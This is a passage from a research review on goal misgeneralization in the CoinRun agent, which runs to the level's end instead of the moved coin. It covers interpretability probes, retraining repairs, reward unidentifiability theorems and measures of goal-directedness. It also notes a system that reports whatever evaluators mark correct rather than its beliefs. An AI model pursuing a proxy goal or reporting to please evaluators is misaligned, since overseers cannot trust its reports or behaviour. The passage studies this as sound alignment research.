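When the group applied Hilton's tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally stopped contributing to the critic's estimate. No single feature picked out coins any more, and several responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. Commenting on the group's post, Hilton said that the lower layers might activate the coin feature less when the coin is in an odd place, or the upper layers might use the feature less when it is active, and guessed that both were happening. A loss in the lower layers would be a failure to recognize the coin, not a change in what the player pursues. Hilton also noted that the group had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their influence. A coin feature with weakened influence could therefore have dropped out of the selection while remaining in the network.

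Some later evidence points to the upper layers. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) paired an ordinary CoinRun agent with an expert trained on moved coins. They then trained switches to choose which of the two would control the player at each step. A switch that received the screen image chose the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. A switch that received only the ordinary agent's features from the layer before its output chose the expert less often when a coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and did so mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

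That may be too strong. Many coins in their levels lay on ledges, so asking for help near ledges was already a good strategy, and a switch that had learned it may have gained little from learning anything subtler. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from those features would be a more direct test. The two studies would still be consistent if the network's middle layers represent the coin but most of that information is lost by the time the actor chooses an action. This is a guess, because the studies examined different networks.

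Hilton's group suspected that the features they could interpret arose because the training levels were varied. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that a network's features for one kind of thing, such as objects, are usually interpretable if and only if the training levels vary enough in that respect. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the group found object detectors. Networks trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of unseen levels, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of their features interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. The judging was subjective and not fully blind, and the group called the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, ordinary CoinRun training probably wouldn't produce a feature for the target that is distinct from the end of the level, because the two never varied independently.

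It also suggests caution about *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares what five kinds of CoinRun agent attend to. Each kind trained on just 10 levels for a million steps, so what these agents attend to may have more to do with memorized levels than with the skills of a fully trained player.

### Is moving right a goal or a skill?

One can object that moving right was never a goal. The way to the coin leads right in every training level, so heading right is as much a part of playing CoinRun well as jumping over saws. On this view, the agent kept all its skills, including moving right, but never had the skill of finding a coin somewhere else. Koch and colleagues come close to agreeing. They call "move right" an action-space proxy, a stand-in for the reward that the agent can follow just by favouring certain buttons, and they suspect that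 agents learn it because it is so simple. The permeable wall also supports the objection, because an agent that keeps going right after the level has effectively ended looks a lot like the reflex on the five-by-five grid, which always outputs "right".

But the CoinRun agent does much more than press right. For example, Hilton's group saw their agent press down to delay a jump, which in one case made it step off a box and onto an enemy. Delaying a jump makes sense as a way to get further along the level. Dodging and waiting both help the agent move right, and moving right doesn't seem to serve any further purpose in the ordinary agent. That is a fair reason to call moving right the goal, at least as a description of behaviour.

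Agents trained with a few randomly placed coins must also be good at travelling right, since most of their coins were there, but they turn aside when a coin lies elsewhere. For them, heading right is plainly a skill that serves a target. The same habit can therefore be a skill in one agent and the closest thing to a goal in another, depending on whether anything overrides it. So it is doubtful that looking for a special kind of part would reveal "the goal" of the ordinary agent.

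A level where the player had to go a long way left before it could go right would help show whether it has a destination or only a preference for the right-hand buttons. It should take the detour if it has a destination and get stuck otherwise. An edit that sent the player left while it kept dodging would help even more. The objection seems right that nobody has yet shown that the actor contains a destination, but wrong that moving right is one skill among many.

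### Repairing the agent

If skill and target are separable, we should be able to repair the agent by replacing its target and keeping its skill. Trinh and colleagues' switch does this crudely, leaving the old agent's weights unchanged and using some of the expert's moves. Both versions of the switch did better on moved coins than the expert alone. The old agent's moves evidently still helped on those levels, which suggests that much of its skill had survived. However, the switch was trained on the test levels, and learning to choose between two imperfect players can improve results even if neither plays well alone.

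Without that extra training, it was hard to know when to call for help. Trinh and colleagues tried calling on the expert whenever the agent's probabilities were spread over many moves. The probabilities mostly spread out after the agent had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, which was too late to prevent the mistake. Calling on the expert at random times worked significantly better.

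Armstrong and colleagues retrained the agent using a proprietary method called ACE. Their agent first learned on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and saved images of what it encountered. The algorithm used these images to construct two reward functions that both fitted the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. It can show a person a typical high-scoring image for each, and the person picks the intended one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the coin reward. Afterwards it got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without the human choice, a version that pursued the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.42%.

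The paper describes the agent as having "continued to learn" on the new levels, which implies that it kept its old weights, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. The amount of training also suggests this, because a network starting from scratch would be very unlikely to reach 71.70% in 100,000 steps. The standard agent had 2,000 times as many steps, and Keshari's agents, after 80 times as many on an easier setting, still got the coin in only about 57% of levels with the coin in its usual place. Training a network from scratch for comparison would have settled the question, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't do this.

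If the ACE agent did reuse its old skill, it is the best evidence that a CoinRun policy factorizes by tuning, since brief training changed its target and most of its competence seems to have remained. The skill did not stay entirely the same, however. In one level, the coin lay at an edge with monsters just beyond it. The standard agent had to get past the monsters to go right, and it stayed stuck on the left. The ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, because the level ends there and the monsters no longer matter. The hazards an agent needs to avoid depend on its target, so even a successful change of target will alter some of the dodging.

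## Can behaviour alone show which part is the goal?

The usual account of the CoinRun agent is that it plays well but pursues the wrong thing. The same recordings also fit an account in which the agent may be pursuing the coin, but training taught it to locate coins by position alone, so it runs to the right-hand end, where it takes the coin to be. In that case, its goal is correct and it fails to recognize where the coin is. Langosco and colleagues come close to this account when they introduce goal misgeneralization with the example of an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere".

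Watching an agent play more levels can't show which of the two accounts is correct unless the observer also assumes something about how the agent turns goals into actions. This is true even of a complete record of what the agent would do in every possible situation.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this in a very general setting. They were interested in people, whose wishes a helpful AI system would have to infer from imperfect behaviour. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains the person's skill along with every bias and blind spot. The pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if

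$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer already knows all of $\pi$, and how the environment works, so further watching would add nothing.

A theorem shows that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. So even a complete record of the policy's behaviour rules out no goal. If an assistant assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its choices under some reward function fall short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

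Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy and are easy to construct from it. The pairs are their answer to the natural suggestion that preferring simple explanations would rule out a planner that ignores its input, which seems contrived. One of them, the greedy pair, reproduced the lookup table's arbitrary moves on the five-by-five grid.

| Planner | Reward function | The CoinRun player, so described |
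|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ would take, 0 for any other | Wants to press exactly the buttons it presses, and succeeds perfectly |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ would take, 0 for any other | Hates pressing exactly those buttons, and fails perfectly |
| Indifferent: follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and presses them anyway |

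### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any program that outputs a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if one adds the instruction "apply the planner to the reward". That instruction is short, so for some small constant $c$,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, a program for $\pi$ becomes a program for the indifferent pair if one adds "ignore the reward and do this":

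$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c.$$

Together, these put the indifferent pair within $2c$ of the simplest compatible pair. Similar reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The constant depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives a chosen pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which these basic operations are short.

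Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few symbols, so a player that skilfully seeks the right-hand end is about as simple to describe as one that wants to avoid it and always chooses the worst plan for doing so.

Showing that simplicity misleads also requires showing that the sensible pair, the one people would endorse, is more complex than the degenerate ones. The paper argues for this but presents it as a conjecture. A sensible pair implies how far a person's choice falls short of the best in every situation, so it contains a lot of detail about biases, while the degenerate pairs imply the same shortfall everywhere. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Finally, thinkers have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

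Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out that these reasons suggest the sensible pair is complicated but don't show that it is more complicated than the policy. The shortest program for $\pi$ might work by applying the sensible planner to the sensible reward. In that case the degenerate pairs, which have $\pi$ built in, would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it. Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and anyone can make up a physics with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Armstrong replied that a sensible pair has to specify the biases as well as the policy, which takes extra information unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the policy.

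Each side is partly right about the grid planner with its stored destination $g$. The player can be in any of 25 cells, and each of the other 24 can be open or walled, so there are about 419 million possible pictures, and the policy gives a move for each. The shortest program for this policy is surely a path-finding routine plus the coordinates of one cell, as Kokotajlo's hypothesis predicts. But if we call the routine and the coordinates together "the planner" and set the reward to zero, we get an indifferent pair that is at most a few symbols longer. Simplicity therefore strongly favours a program with a stored destination over a table of 419 million moves, but it gives almost no reason to call the destination a goal instead of part of the skill.

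So Kokotajlo's objection to the conjecture succeeds, and for a policy like this one the sensible pair is about as simple as any. But the pairs are nearly tied, and a different programming language could change which is simpler. Kokotajlo suggested that a measure that also counts running time might suit finite minds better. Armstrong and Mindermann cover such measures in an appendix, where the indifferent pair still scores well because it takes no longer to run than the policy does.

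### Three accounts of one run

Suppose $\pi$ is the CoinRun agent's policy, leaving aside its occasional deaths. Let $R_{\text{end}}$ be a reward for reaching the right-hand end and $R_{\text{coin}}$ a reward for reaching the coin. Let $p_{\text{best}}$ be a planner that finds the best policy for any reward, and let $p_{\text{pos}}$ be the same planner with one fault: wherever the reward function refers to the coin, it substitutes the right-hand end. Then

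$$p_{\text{best}}(R_{\text{end}}) = p_{\text{pos}}(R_{\text{coin}}) = p_\pi(0) = \pi.$$

The player takes the same steps whether we explain them with $R_{\text{end}}$, $R_{\text{coin}}$ or a reward of zero. With $R_{\text{end}}$, the agent is skilled but has the wrong goal. With $R_{\text{coin}}$, it has the right goal but a faulty way of finding coins, so the failure is one of capability. With a reward of zero, it has habits, such as pressing right and jumping at saws, and no goal that could have gone wrong.

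Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. Recognizing a coin doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a network that can't pick out coins has a perceptual fault and also can't represent a reward that depends on coins.

Some further tests would separate particular versions of these accounts.

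| Test | Seeks the end | Seeks the coin, goes by position | Simple reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| The route to the end first leads a long way left | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Gets stuck |
| The player is at the end, with the coin in view behind it | Stays | Turns back if it can revise its guess, otherwise stays | Keeps pushing right |
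| Researchers train the network to locate coins, without rewarding it for reaching them | Still goes to the end | Goes to the coin if its planner uses the new information | Still pushes right |

The CoinRun agent has already been in the situation in the third row, and it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall. This counts against a coin-seeker that corrects itself when it finds no coin at the end, but not against one that never updates. A network without memory would find it hard to act on a failed search anyway, since it keeps no record of the empty end once that is off the screen. The agent also runs straight through a permeable end wall. This is inconclusive too, because it counts equally against an agent that wants to be at the wall and one that expects the coin there. A defender of either account can reply that the target, or the supposed coin, is always further right.

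If the fault in $p_{\text{pos}}$ is permanent, no level can separate $p_{\text{best}}(R_{\text{end}})$ from $p_{\text{pos}}(R_{\text{coin}})$, because the two policies are equal by construction. Behaviour also can't rule out an indifferent planner with every detour built in. The fourth test can do more because it changes the network instead of only observing a fixed policy. But the extra training might alter the target as well as the perception.

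Retraining with a reward for moved coins would be less informative. Shah and colleagues classify a failure as goal misgeneralization only if quick tuning could get the model to do the intended task in the new setting. But a policy that seeks the end of the level could learn quickly by acquiring a new goal, and a policy that seeks coins could learn quickly by learning what coins look like. If both learned quickly, the definition would put them in the same class.

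Whether the agent has a wrong goal or a wrong belief makes no difference to predicting its moves. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two theories of gravity that agree on every possible observation, so that no data could change their relative probability and either would serve equally well for predictions. The distinction matters when someone wants to help the agent achieve its goal, or to repair it. In CoinRun, both diagnoses happen to recommend the same repair, training on levels where the coin's position varies.

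### What more levels can settle

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, had known about milder forms of this problem for years. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two of them. Representational unidentifiability arises because different numbers can express the same incentives. For any positive $\alpha$ and any constant $c$, the rewards $R$ and $\alpha R + c$ lead to the same best policies in every environment. For example, valuing four cells at (1, 2, 3, 4) is equivalent to valuing them at (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour and no experiment can exclude it.

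Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards really differ but the environments tried so far don't distinguish them. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a cell $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value a cell $y$ that lies on some of the shortest paths. If the experimenter moves the walls and the agent goes to $y$ whenever $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, then it must also value $y$.

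Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely rewire the environment can remove all ambiguity of the experimental kind with few experiments. The experimenter first pairs up the cells and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other cell in the pair. Each round halves the candidates for the best cell, and the same procedure finds the worst. Then, from every other cell, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best cell or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds give the cell's value. For $d$ cells and an accuracy of $\epsilon$, the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$. On the 25-cell grid, about 17 experiments would give every cell's value to within a hundredth of the range. A single environment can be much less informative. In Amin and Singh's simulated mazes,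 where rewards went up to 10, the best estimate from any one maze was still off by more than 5 on some cell.

The original CoinRun levels show experimental unidentifiability, as Langosco and colleagues observe, and moving the coin separates the two rewards. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. If the player were a coin-seeker with a permanent fault, someone using their method would confidently conclude that it valued the right-hand end. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the observer doesn't assume that the agent is rational. Adding environments doesn't remove it.

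### Assuming something about the planner

If we assume the agent plans optimally, we can again infer its goal from its behaviour. An optimal coin-seeker would go to the moved coin, so an agent that doesn't must want something else. But this assumption also makes us treat every mistake as a preference. If an agent runs into a saw, we have to conclude that it wanted to, or at least didn't mind.

A common compromise is to assume that the agent usually makes good choices but sometimes errs at random, with worse mistakes less likely. Under this assumption, an occasional collision with a saw can be explained as an error. But if an agent that seeks the coin makes the same mistake on every level, the mistake will be misread as a preference, because random errors wouldn't be so consistent.

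An observer can infer an irrational planner's goal if they know how the planner is irrational. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with two possible rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward the person prefers. Similarly, anyone who knew that the CoinRun agent located coins by position could infer that it wanted coins. But in CoinRun, the fault in the planner is itself in dispute.

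Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that every method of inferring rewards needs some model of how rewards lead to behaviour. Several rewards usually fit the behaviour even when the model is right. A wrong model can make the inferred reward badly wrong, though they cite experiments in which making the model more accurate reduced the error. In 2019, Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and others tried to learn this model, called the planner, from data instead of assuming it. They learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

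One can also make skill part of the definition of an agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent robustly capable if it responds optimally to every change in its environment. In its example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's readings, and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero. A robustly capable system that aims at true answers will stop reporting "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other readings, so one that keeps reporting "no wind" must have a different goal. This definition excludes the coin-seeker with bad eyesight. But two goals can still be impossible to tell apart if the environments that would separate them are unavailable. For example, an honest system, which reports what it believes, behaves the same as one that reports whatever its human evaluators would mark as correct,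 as long as the evaluators are always right. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee the honest system.

We can reasonably assume that the CoinRun agent has some competence, because training put strong pressure on the network to get past obstacles and it visibly does so on new levels. That is a good reason to reject the pair in which the agent is perfectly perverse. There is much less reason to assume that the network can recognize a coin in an unusual place, since training never required that. Assuming that the agent is skilled at moving through levels therefore does little to settle whether it wants to reach the end or wants the coin but misplaces it.

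Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem in their CoinRun work by assuming from the outset that the agent's goal was at fault. On their account, the training data left the goal open and the agent learned the simplest one that fitted. In their repair, a human chooses what the agent should pursue from then on, and that choice is enough to settle the matter without knowing what the old agent was pursuing.

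### Looking inside

Evidence from inside an agent can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, in which case it estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both algorithms call here, because her chance of winning looks high from the cards and low from Bob's confidence. Anyone who could read Alice's algorithm would know what she wanted, provided that a variable named "card estimate" really was an estimate based on the cards.

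*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the stronger claim that having preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that an observer chooses. The theorem supports this for behaviour alone, but the claim seems too strong for an agent whose internals we can inspect. If changing $g$ sends the grid planner to any chosen cell, that is a fact about the program, whether or not we call $g$ a goal.

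Even when an agent has explicit targets, its failures can't always be classified clearly as goal or capability failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose targets and estimate whether they can reach each one. Such an agent may choose a bad target because it wrongly believes the target is reachable. According to the paper, correcting these beliefs reduces both goal and capability misgeneralization, because judging whether a target is reachable is itself a skill. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes a related problem in real-world systems, where pursuing the wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure too.

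A trained network's activations aren't labelled, so researchers have to interpret them before drawing conclusions. Suppose they found a variable in the CoinRun network that always pointed to the right-hand end, and the player always went where it pointed. The variable could be the network's target or its estimate of where the coin is, and as long as it never pointed anywhere else, there would be no difference between the two. If Hilton's guess is right and the coin feature responds less when the coin is in an odd place, that would be better evidence of a recognition failure. Researchers could then switch the feature on at the moved coin's position. If the player turned towards the coin and still avoided the saws, that would support the coin-seeking account in a way that no recording of the unedited agent could.

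## When does describing a policy by its goal tell us something real?

Any goal can be made to fit any policy, but some goal descriptions are far more useful than others. If we describe the CoinRun player as heading for the right-hand end and getting past whatever is in the way, we can predict roughly what it will do on a new level. We can't predict anything from the description "it wants to press exactly the buttons it presses" until someone lists the buttons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of belief and desire on this kind of difference, and researchers have since turned it into formulas that score how goal-directed a policy's behaviour looks.

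### Real patterns

The intentional stance is Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. An observer works out what the thing would want and believe, and expects it to act accordingly. In what Dennett calls the physical stance, the observer instead calculates what the thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. If someone throws a brick at a person, an observer using the intentional stance can easily predict that the person will duck, but the physical calculation would be far too long to carry out.

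In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks when a pattern is really there. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes fewer. If a few dots are wrong, the rule plus a list of exceptions is still shorter. If enough dots are wrong, the list is so long that using the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them bit by bit, even if no one has thought of that description.

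For a policy, the dot-by-dot description is a lookup table. The table for the five-by-five grid with walls would take about 839 million bits, while the planner would take perhaps a few thousand, so "it takes the shortest path to that cell" describes a real pattern. The reflex has an even shorter description, the single word "right", and mentioning a goal would only make it longer. A goal description therefore has to be shorter than the shortest alternative, not just the lookup table.

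Dennett also thinks two patterns in the same data can be equally real. Suppose one observer predicts the CoinRun player by its destination and another by its habits of pressing right and jumping at obstacles. Both will sometimes be wrong, perhaps on different levels, but both may still do much better than chance. According to Dennett, there need not be a deeper fact making one of them right.

### Three views of what a goal is

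In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give a mathematical basis to the view that goals are only a useful way of describing things. They interpret a system by imagining an environment in which its behaviour would be the best way to bring about some event. The environment represents the system's supposed beliefs, and the event represents its supposed goal. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and there are usually many. Even a stone has a goal in this sense, so having one doesn't distinguish one kind of system from another.

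The second view, Dennett's, is that goals are real patterns in behaviour. The best argument for it is that people win bets by relying on some attributions of goals and lose by relying on others, whatever the observer prefers. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but as Dennett points out, nobody has got rich by betting on them. The patterns in behaviour can also be tested by experiment. For example, the meaning of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window predicts how many people it will attract in New York and in Tokyo better than the colour of its lettering does.

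On the third view, goals are internal states that cause behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists as structures in their brains. Abel and Ho likewise treat goals as representations that control behaviour. The strongest reason to hold this view is that it lets us predict what would happen if someone changed the state. If we know that the grid planner stores its destination in $g$, we know how to send it somewhere else by changing $g$, which we couldn't learn from a description of its past behaviour.

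Dennett replies that very different processes can produce the same pattern. One program can print black and white stripes and then add noise. Another can scatter dots more densely around five centres, then sharpen the result by repeatedly changing each dot to match the majority of its neighbours. Both pictures have stripes, but only the first program contains an instruction to print a stripe with sharp edges. Similarly, a bird's wing is shaped to suit the laws of aerodynamics but doesn't contain a statement of them.

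There may be cases like this in animals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites recordings from mice suggesting that the animals represent their progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself.

The second view is enough to justify saying that the CoinRun agent pursued the end of the level. An editable goal component would have to be a goal in the third sense. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) falls between the two. It proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, and whether its actions are best given those beliefs and some goal. The CoinRun and maze networks have no memory, so the test would have no beliefs to track from one step to the next.

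### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a path, $\tau$, and considers two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to moves. An agent has a reward function, $R$, and usually takes the best move for it, with occasional errors. Each kind is a weighted mixture of many possibilities:

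$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta(d)\,p(\tau \mid d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are priors, which express how plausible the observer found each reward function or device before seeing the path. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

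Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device explanations of paths through a grid with four coloured balloons. Each agent has one of the balloons as its goal. The devices respond only to the last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. Results are given as a negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(\tau)$, so a lower number means a better explanation. For a path that went straight to the magenta balloon, the agents scored 11.31 and the devices 18.16. For one that ran in circles, the agents scored 37.48 and the devices 18.01. A path that turned right at every wall was also better explained as a device, although an observer might say that the player wanted to avoid walls.

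An "agent" in this sense doesn't have to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

### The gridworld test of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use these mixtures to define goal misgeneralization formally. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the changed environment and, on average over its paths there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The same calculation ranks the possible behavioural objectives, since each reward's probability given the path is proportional to $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$.

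They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path.

| Path | $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the usual goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

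In the second row, the difference is 15.9, so the path is about $e^{15.9}$, or 8 million, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The player also misses the intended goal, so this is goal misgeneralization. In the third row, the difference favors the device mixture by about 3, so the probability of the agent mixture is roughly 5% (the table's 6.7% comes from unrounded figures). Both mixtures explain the wandering badly, but the agent mixture explains it slightly worse, so this counts as a capability failure. The last row gets the same verdict as the second and differs from it only in the reward.

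Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with rules they wrote, not with trained networks. Some paths always follow a shortest route, while others move at random for up to 50 steps or until they meet the familiar route. The test therefore shows that the formula sorts clear cases as intended, but not that the CoinRun network is an agent. They say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that useful priors over objectives are hard to choose.

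### How the observer's choices affect the verdict

The small grid shows how much the choice of rewards matters. Suppose the coin has moved to the top right corner and the player takes four steps right along the middle row. Let the devices be the four reflexes, "always right", "always up" and so on, each with a prior of ¼. Only one of them fits, so $p_{\text{dev}} = 0.25$. Let the agents never err, and let them choose at random when two moves are equally good. With all 25 cells as possible destinations, an agent bound for the right end of the row takes this path with certainty. An agent bound for any of the other four cells in the right-hand column takes it with probability $(½)^4$, because going up or down would have been equally good at each step. No other destination fits, so

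$$p_{\text{agt}} = \frac{1 + 4 \times \frac{1}{16}}{25} = 0.05.$$

The probability of an agent is $0.05/0.30$, or 17%. For the same four steps by the player, this probability changes with the destinations the observer considers. If the observer considers only the right end of the row and the moved coin, then $p_{\text{agt}} = (1 + \frac{1}{16})/2 = 0.53$, and the probability of an agent rises to 68%. If the coin is the only candidate, it is 20%.

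Orseau and colleagues report a similar reversal. One of their players set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing the player as a device scored 64.49, while describing it as an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.14 (lower is better). When the researchers allowed the agent to change goals occasionally, its score improved to 30.30, making the agent description the better one.

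The choice of devices matters just as much. In Langosco and colleagues' test, a device receives only its last move and the kind of cell it is facing, whereas the agent models receive the player's position. The device can therefore hardly find its way across a maze. If devices also received the player's position, one of them would be a complete table of correct moves towards the usual goal, and it would reproduce the misgeneralizing path perfectly. Whether the device mixture matched the agent models would then depend on how much prior weight the observer gave that table.

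Weighting every possible program by its length doesn't avoid the choice, because any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed amount of program length. Simplicity couldn't single out one planner–reward pair for much the same reason. Penalizing running time as well would count against devices, but this calculation ignores the time agents spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the agents' prior to compensate. They call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

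McGregor and colleagues regard a mechanical description and a goal description as two explanations of the same behaviour that can both be true, rather than as competing hypotheses about what kind of thing the system is. A probability of 0.9999 therefore means that one set of goal-based models predicted the path far better than one set of reactive models. It is not the probability that the network contains a goal.

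### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid the choice of devices by comparing every policy with random moves. They start with a utility function $U$, which plays the same part as a reward function, and model agents that pursue it with varying reliability. When all the relevant facts are visible, the models have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,Q_\beta(s,a)\right),$$

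where $Q_\beta$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, adjusted for the randomness of later moves. When $\beta$ is zero, the modelled agent moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes a perfect optimizer. For any given level of success, this model is as random as possible, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the best of these models predicts the policy than random guessing does:

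$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Guessing gives $\ln ½ = -0.69$, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and its behaviour is equally predictable.

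MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour gives that the policy is aiming at $U$. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues placed a player on a windy grid beside a cliff and widened the goal from one square to four. The player's policy was always optimal, but its MEG score for reaching the goal fell as the goal got wider, because more policies would have done well. The score stayed high when the researchers searched for the utility function that maximised it instead of fixing one in advance, because the player always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained its behaviour better.

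If the utility function can refer to the policy's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, much as the greedy planner–reward pair fits any policy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer define utility over other variables, such as the player's position. MEG also depends on which situations the policy encounters, so getting the coin and reaching the end of the level would get the same score on the original CoinRun levels.

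Rajcic and Søgaard cite problems like these to argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They give the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. This is a weak objection, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and a maze without cheese gives no evidence about whether the mouse wants some. Rajcic and Søgaard also show that the calculation becomes unmanageable when several agents respond to one another, but that problem doesn't arise for these small policies because they play alone.

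Their objection about how specific a goal is seems stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want any cheese, this piece of cheese, or something yellow. Extra tests can rule out some of these, but there are always finer distinctions to draw. They also doubt that looking inside would help, since different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from the raw weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that a goal can't be found inside a particular network, because a variable can have a clear role in one network but be in a different place in another.

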